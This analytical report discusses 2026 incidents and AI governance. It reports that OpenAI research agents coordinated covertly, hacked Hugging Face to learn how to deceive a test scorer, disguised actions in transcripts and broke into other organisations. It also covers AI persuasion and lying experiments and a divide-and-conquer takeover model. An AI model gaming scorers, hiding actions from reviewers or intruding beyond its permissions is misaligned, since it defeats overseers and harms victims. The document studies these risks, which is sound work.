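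*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their own work. Roko's case for a world of many AIs depended on AIs finding it hard to coordinate. These agents had no shared plan at the start, yet more than 50 of them found and began using the board within a few hours of its first message.

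The investigators also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. The common account was that they wanted to steal an answer key, but they had little need for one. Errors in the test had made many of their tasks impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They believed, however, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

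The agents' efforts to deceive the scorer also matter for detection. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed, an agent disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts, and a more capable agent could defeat such a review by falsifying its transcripts. Hugging Face's logs were harder for OpenAI's agents to falsify because they were on another company's computers. An outside victim's records are therefore useful for the same reason as the banks' records in the Wirecard case.

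OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July and focused mostly on the last week. The inquiry excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and how OpenAI had conducted its investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators stated that it had made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

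In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging firms from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that the work should go to people with no relationship to protect. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible.

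The counts of agents and messages are probably close to right, since they come from a large body of records and OpenAI had no obvious reason to inflate them. The motive is less certain because it is inferred from the agents' reasoning, but the investigators read enough of that reasoning to make their account more plausible than simple theft of answers. The inquiry could not establish who at OpenAI had known about the warnings in May and June, or why they let the tests go on, and the only detailed account of that comes from OpenAI. METR was there by invitation and lacked the legal powers and fixed term of South Africa's Public Protector. It has since called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it expects to take weeks or months and to need deep access (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

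### Who had the power to act

OpenAI could act fastest because it ran the agents. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the research model. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That month, several prominent researchers called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry. Early in September OpenAI introduced a new model, Astra. By OpenAI's assessment, Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

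OpenAI had less reason to publicise incidents that nobody else had connected to it. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in late July it was also seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted. OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki by saying that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour.

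Nolan found that no US law required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki incident, but would not say when. Without that date, it is unclear whether the duty prompted OpenAI to report before the press did.

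The federal government had several ways to get involved. The FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were behind it, and the administration could have used the pending release as leverage. After the Hugging Face attack, the Democratic representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and the company refused to answer. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September about the undisclosed activity and the restrictions on outside auditors. As members of the minority party, they could ask questions but not force an answer, like the South African opposition before the ANC allowed an inquiry. Ryan promised hearings if his party won the House in November, which it did.

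State prosecutors moved sooner and had more power to compel answers. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. Both attorneys general are Republicans. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened his own investigation and sued on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

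California's case relies on general law rather than rules written for AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community at large, and that the company deceived the public about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings gives that charge some support. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosure partly supports that reply but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

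Rivalry mostly helped the defenders. Anthropic searched its records because a competitor had admitted a failure. It could then present its own incidents as less serious, and did so at some length in its post. Reporters competed to find more sites. Attorneys general from both parties could win credit for confronting OpenAI, and no state needed another's permission to act. The agents did not try to turn these organisations against each other.

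### How far the incidents support the pluralist argument

Pluralists can point out that one disclosure led to others. Hugging Face published its warning on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on the 20th, and Anthropic began its own search on the 23rd. By the 27th, Anthropic had found three other break-ins by its own models and was notifying the organisations affected. No authority planned this sequence, and it worked because several organisations could investigate independently and publish what they found. Similarly, in the German wiki case, a handful of volunteers exposed something that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had not disclosed.

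The record of the victims is less encouraging, though only four have reactions that are known in any detail. Hugging Face recognised an AI attack, the wiki's moderator took the activity for spam, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing. Four cases are far too few to establish a rate, but suppose that one victim in four recognises an intrusion, independently of the others. An AI that enters ten organisations then has a 94% chance of being recognised by at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰), compared with 44% if it enters only two. An AI that wanted influence could therefore lower its risk by entering only a few useful targets.

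The evidence is also biased, because only incidents that someone discovered can be counted. The known incidents were conspicuous. Agents made thousands of edits on a public site under names that pointed to their maker, and their attempts at deception were mostly aimed at a test scorer. Satter and Seetharaman quote Von Arx on the remaining activity: "We have no idea how much is out there".

The incidents are weakest as evidence about motives. A company that discovers a stolen password has every reason to act, because it has been harmed. Captured institutions can instead benefit from cooperating, as the television owners whom Montesinos paid did. OpenAI's agents offered their victims nothing, so the victims had no reason to ignore what they found.

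## Rival AI companies in 2026: a refusal and an attempted slowdown

OpenAI's agents gave their victims no reason to stay silent, but AI companies faced a harder test twice in 2026, because each could profit by not joining the others. In February, Anthropic refused contract terms that the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) wanted from every AI supplier, and its competitors had to decide whether to refuse too. From July, staff and executives at several companies warned that the industry might have to slow down, although any company that did so alone would fall behind.

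### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their contracts barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits caused no trouble at first. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal court ruling on the dispute, recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and added an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

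That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted written assurances on these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current AI is too unreliable to fire weapons without a human. He also objected that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it from using AI to combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

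Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

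Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and many other agencies began removing Claude within days.

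### What the rivals supplied

Before the deadline, more than 200 employees at Google and OpenAI warned in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They thought this strategy could work only if the companies did not know where the others stood, and they asked their leaders to refuse together.

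Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms earlier that week. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the deal as stricter than Anthropic's earlier contract. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the terms Google accepted about two months later.

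| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited, under wording added on 2 March | "Should not be used for" it, with no enforceable duty |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for now | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" it without appropriate human oversight, with no enforceable duty |
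| Control over safeguards | Anthropic trains the model but cannot see or alter it once deployed | OpenAI runs its own safeguards, in the cloud only | Google must adjust its safety filters on request |

OpenAI gave the Pentagon the general permission that Anthropic had refused, but added different protections. It kept the model on its own cloud service, where its staff could check how the Pentagon used it. It also maintained that the contract held the Pentagon to the weapons and surveillance rules in force when they signed. The protections are weakest on autonomous weapons, where the contract bans only what existing rules already restrict. Google conceded more than OpenAI. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's deal lacked even OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

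By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in, and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms it had denied Anthropic. Answering her question would require the full contracts.

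The staff letter assumed that the companies, like Weingast's citizens, would resist if they knew that others would join them. But OpenAI knew where Anthropic stood, since Amodei had published his refusal. The companies lacked a reason to forgo a contract that the government could give to someone else. OpenAI gave a more public-spirited explanation, writing that it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies, had asked for the same terms to be open to everyone, and opposed Anthropic's designation. Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", but OpenAI amended it rather than withdrawing.

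In Peru, Montesinos had to bribe every large television channel, because a single honest one could broadcast the story. A buyer facing a boycott, by contrast, needs only one supplier to give in. If each of nine suppliers would refuse with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all nine refuse is only about 13%. So the competition that protects a country from depending on one AI company also makes it harder for the companies to refuse anything together.

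Some resistance did cross company lines. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees eventually signed the open letter, and that some backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. Nearly 600 Google employees opposed their company's deal before it was signed, but failed to stop it. In 2018 a similar revolt had forced Google out of a military drone project. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over that project, said that layoffs had since weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise.

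### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic went to court under two laws, because the Pentagon had used both. It won under one and lost under the other.

On 27 August the federal district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, warned of hidden back doors. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

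The judge also found the officials' own conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a different result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but the Pentagon would need new versions, which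 Anthropic would also shape.

The judges added that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views. That conflicts with the California court's finding of retaliation. The courts disagree less about the statutes, since the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

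Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighboring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deceptive or subversive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

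### A government's power over an AI company

The Pentagon had a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, was the only outside group to support the government in the appeal. It argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). An elected government that depends on a supplier's moral judgement has given up some of its authority. The district court agreed that the Pentagon could choose its vendors freely. The dispute was over whether it could also threaten the company's business with everyone else.

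The speed of the response is partly good news for pluralists. Nonplus relied on governments to stop an AI company from seizing power alone, and in this case a government cut a leading developer out of many agencies within a week. A government that found a misaligned AI in its systems could use the same powers to remove it.

But those powers can serve anyone who can influence the officials who hold them. Under the appeals court's reading, an official does not have to show that a supplier had bad motives. An AI that advised the Pentagon and wanted fewer restrictions could truthfully point out that a careful competitor trains its models to refuse some orders, and recommend a replacement. Courts might eventually intervene, but the California ruling took six months, and the companies that replaced Anthropic had signed within about two months.

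The government also could not easily do without Anthropic, and its agencies kept seeking access to Mythos. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that by late September a leaked share prospectus showed the company seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. The designation drove away some customers and gave Anthropic's rivals an opportunity, but the company survived. Its product was so hard to replace that it could withstand a refusal that would have ruined a smaller supplier.

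### The attempt to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Two non-profits organised it, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

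The signers were worried about AI that automates AI research. They saw a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research, but none of them promised to slow down.

Altman went somewhat further in a podcast interview that day. He said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt (Axios). Other companies did not have to match OpenAI's pause.

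Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named the obstacle in its title. Suppose that two companies each value a joint slowdown at 4 and a race at 2. A company that races while the other slows gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. Each company gains 1 by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. A penalty above 1 for racing would make slowing the better choice, but if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2. This explains why the signers wanted technical tools as well as rules, since the harder violations are to detect, the heavier the penalty must be. The example leaves out Chinese developers, who would not be bound by an agreement among American firms.

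### How competition law cuts both ways

Even companies that trusted each other could not simply agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit output, because scarcity raises prices. A pact to train fewer or smaller models would limit output, and a safety motive would not automatically excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

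The law allows other kinds of restraint. A company may delay a model on its own, and several may do so at the same time if they have not agreed to it. Competitors may also lobby the government together for rules that would bind them all. The July statement is lobbying of this kind, and its legality is one reason to address such a request to Washington instead of to the other companies.

The same law protects the rivalry that pluralists rely on. Without that law, AI companies could divide up customers, fix prices or agree to keep quiet about each other's accidents. If they had formed a cartel, Anthropic would have had less reason to search its own records after OpenAI's admission.

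Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. These positions are partly compatible, because sharing test results or warnings about an attack carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to train. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

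The subscribers will have to show an agreement, and similar public statements by executives don't necessarily amount to one. The suit may still discourage restraint before any court rules on it. A company that must defend a podcast remark has good reason to say less next time, and perhaps to avoid meetings where rivals could compare dangerous test results. In *AI & Antitrust*, a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the responding antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would harm competition less, because an exemption broad enough to cover the pace of training could also hide an ordinary cartel.

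### A "morally binding" commitment

While the legal question remained open, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were planning a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their representatives had met since July, Görgen writes, and a launch was expected by early 2027. Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without the government. The body is meant, among other things, to define how companies report incidents, although OpenAI had waited weeks to tell Australia that an agent had broken into a government health portal.

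On 29 September about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House. The company leaders and Trump signed a commitment that the leaders called "morally binding". It encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said this committee would be each company's own board of directors.

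Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. In the game above, such a commitment changes little unless breaking it damages a company's reputation enough to outweigh the gain from racing. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company has broken it if only the boards see the audits. As Görgen describes it, the agreement also sets no limit on the speed of development, so a company could race without breaking it.

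OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). News of that decision came the day before the White House lunch, so the commitment cannot have caused it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. By early December, Anthropic's strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's was Gemini 4. The companies were still releasing new models, and Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful ones that they had not released. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a delayed release whether development has slowed.

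The industry split most clearly in that month's midterm elections, when AI campaign groups spent money against each other. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, was funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so a Democratic landslide may explain much of the difference. Still, because AI companies and investors backed both sides, candidates who favoured regulation could find money within the industry.

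### When division helps and when it hurts

Rivalry helped to expose OpenAI's agents but weakened Anthropic's refusal. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) offers a model in which both results are possible. The paper is about a conflict between people whose work AI replaces and the interests that want to replace them, but its mathematics applies to any conflict in which defenders fight one after another.

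Suppose that the defenders have a fixed total strength F, split into *m* equal parts, and that a united opponent has strength *s*F. If *s* is 1, the two sides are equal overall. The opponent brings its full force to each battle but meets only one part, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength on the field. The defenders therefore win a battle with probability

*p* = (F/*m*) ÷ (F/*m* + *s*F) = 1/(1 + *sm*).

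If the defenders win the first battle, the war is over. If they lose, the fight moves on to the next part, and each later victory pushes the opponent back one place. The defenders win the war once they are one victory ahead, while the opponent has to get *m* victories ahead. This is a version of the gambler's ruin, a standard problem about two players who bet until one is broke. The defenders' chance of winning the war is

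*q* = (1 − (*sm*)ᵐ) ÷ (1 − (*sm*)ᵐ⁺¹),

or *m*/(*m* + 1) when *sm* is exactly 1. With three parts and equal total strength, *sm* is 3, and *q* is (1 − 27)/(1 − 81) = 26/80, or 32.5%. Of that, 25 points come from winning the first battle and the other 7.5 from recovering after a defeat.

| Opponent's strength relative to all defenders | 1 part | 3 parts | 5 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
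| One tenth | 91% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Half | 67% | 58% | 40% | 10% |
| Equal | 50% | 32.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Double | 33% | 17% | 10% | 2.5% |

Splitting up gives the defenders more chances, but each part is less likely to win than a united force. If the attacker has a tenth of the defenders' total strength, each of five parts is twice as strong as the attacker. A part wins only two-thirds of its battles, compared with 91% for a united force, but the attacker would need to get five victories ahead, which seldom happens. If the attacker matches the defenders' total strength, each of the five parts is badly outmatched, and the extra chances do not make up for it. The formula also implies that splitting from one part into two helps only if the attacker has less than half of the defenders' total strength. Even against the weakest attacker in the table, twenty parts do worse than one.

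OpenAI's agents resembled the weak opponent. They had no lasting control over anyone, and one alert company was enough to start the discoveries that followed. The Pentagon was strong, with a budget and legal powers that no single AI company could match, and it dealt with the suppliers separately. The comparison is loose, because most of the suppliers chose to trade with the Pentagon rather than fight it.

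### Why the parts do not unite

Park and Tegmark also asked when separate defenders would agree to join forces. In their model, each must pay a cost *c* now in return for a benefit *b* in every later period if their side wins, and any one of them can veto the plan. A member agrees only if

*b* × (gain in the chance of winning) ÷ (*e*ʳ − 1) is at least *c*,

where *r* measures how heavily the member discounts the future. Uniting five parts against an equal opponent raises the chance of victory by 30 percentage points. A patient member, with *r* = 0.1, will agree if the benefit per period is at least about 35% of the cost. An impatient one, with *r* = 1, will agree only if it is more than 5.7 times the cost. A company in a race for the next model, or the next contract, probably behaves more like the second.

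They identify four other reasons to stay apart. A member may underestimate the harm from losing, expect to gain from the opponent's victory, consider defeat certain, or consider victory certain. The supplier that expects to take over an excluded rival's contract is an example of the second. To illustrate defeatism, they quote Amodei's earlier argument that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people without such scruples would build it. In 2026 he was asking the government to make coordination possible, which suggests that such beliefs can change when people see an alternative.

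Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. They describe how packaging companies funded an anti-litter campaign that set environmentalists who wanted to clean up rubbish against those who wanted less packaging. This shows that the tactic exists, but not how often it works, because they chose cases that fit the model and did not look for campaigns in which divided opponents won.

### Problems with the model

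Division is a disadvantage here because total strength is assumed to be fixed. In the opening example of ten independent institutions, the assumption was that adding more never weakens the others. Real checks fall between these two cases. Splitting one newspaper into five would leave each with fewer reporters. But dividing a state into a court, a newspaper and a bank creates different powers, and merging them would not enable judges to publish news or reporters to freeze accounts.

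In the model, all parts are also interchangeable, and losses don't change the balance of forces. But an intruder who captures a regulator gains its powers, so an early defeat could make every later battle harder. A visible defeat can have the opposite effect by alerting everyone else. In South Africa, Zuma's sudden dismissal of his finance minister united people who had tolerated slower abuses.

Real opponents don't always attack in sequence, either. If an AI approached every institution at once, the defenders would have no time to learn from the first failure. The model also assumes that everyone knows who the opponent is and that a battle is under way. These are the hardest things to establish in a takeover without force, and unity doesn't help defenders if they unite against the wrong side.

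The opponent may be divided too. In the general version of the formula, two equally strong sides split into the same number of parts each have a 50% chance of winning. Roko hoped that a world of many AIs would be divided in this way. If the AIs unite and five institutions do not, the institutions' chance falls from 50% to 20% by Park and Tegmark's arithmetic.

Finally, the model does not distinguish between remaining separate and fighting alone. Organisations can keep their own staff, evidence and incentives and still agree in advance to respond together. AI companies could run separate monitoring systems and commit to halting a type of test as soon as any one of them finds that such a test has let an agent escape. They would still have many chances to notice a problem, and no company would have to stop alone. Under present competition law, they would probably want a regulator's approval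 before signing.

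## Experiments on AI persuasion and bargaining among rivals

Park and Tegmark's model starts with defenders who are already divided. To create such divisions, an AI would have to persuade individuals, bargain with several parties at once, give each a different account of the others, and keep this up for months or years. Researchers have measured persuasion and bargaining in some detail, but they know much less about whether an AI could sustain separate deceptions over time.

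Before today's chatbots existed, Carnegie Endowment's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances* (2017) warned that an enemy could use AI to break up a military coalition. The enemy might release a doctored version of an intercepted radio message so that the allies stop trusting the real one, or time a fake video of a leader criticising an ally to coincide with an advance. The allies would eventually expose the video, but perhaps too late to reverse the enemy's gains. The article proposed stricter security standards for the links over which allies share secrets. It discussed AI mainly as a tool for forgers and hackers, whereas most later experiments study AI that talks to people.

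### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

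| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

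The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of about 90 seconds. At that pace it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

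Some institutions already impose such limits. Courts cap the length of written arguments, and regulators can take a week to answer a letter. An official who consults a chatbot an hour before a meeting has no such protection. Even with the limits, though, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This shows that the effect extends beyond survey answers, but giving up £1 is easier than giving up a career, as an official might have to.

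Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slower approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

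Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

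The result is good evidence against the idea that an AI could gradually move public opinion by slanting a popular chatbot's answers, but it is weaker evidence about advisers inside institutions. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy, so its small effect may partly reflect a lack of opportunities. If only one user in ten ever discussed the policy, for example, an average shift of 1 point would mean a shift of 10 points among those who did. A banking regulator who uses an AI adviser brings up banking every day and asks for recommendations, so the adviser can argue openly.

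Officials may be harder to persuade than the public because they know their subject. In Hackenburg's experiments, however, the AI's lead was only modestly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less informed ones (7.0 points).

The 21-point shift may not last. If it faded as quickly as the ones Hackenburg followed up, only about 3 points would remain after some months. An AI would have to keep renewing its arguments, and it is unclear whether the effects of repeated open conversations add up or people grow tired of them. How large a shift an AI needs also depends on its target. One point can decide a close election, but to capture a committee, an AI would have to change the views of a few particular people a great deal.

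Election campaigns have struggled to get voters to talk to an AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterms whose chatbots texted voters. Only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets between 170 and 340 long conversations. Tadepalli adds that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements and still did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence that AI persuasion is ineffective, since a national swing could hide a modest effect and advertisements don't converse with voters as chatbots do.

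Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. An AI adviser inside a ministry already has its users' attention, so this obstacle would protect voters better than it protects institutions.

### Different stories for different people

Tailoring a message to its audience seems to help less than many people feared. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that messages customised for each recipient persuaded little more than a single generic message. Simon describes a similar result from a British study of more than 42,000 people, in which including many facts made messages more persuasive but using personal details had little effect.

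These experiments tailored arguments for the same position to different listeners. Divide and rule instead requires telling each party a different falsehood about the others. Its success depends on whether people believe false claims they hear in private and still believe them after talking to someone else.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The AI could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against.

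In the same experiments, however, later corrections reversed the false beliefs. Hearing the case against the conspiracy noticeably changed the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while hearing the case for it had little effect. If officials behave similarly, an AI could not rely on one deceived institution to spread a story to the next, and a single conversation with a well-informed outsider might undo the deception.

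But these participants received the corrections as part of an experiment. An institution might dismiss a correction from a rival as an attack, as BaFin did with the warnings about Wirecard.

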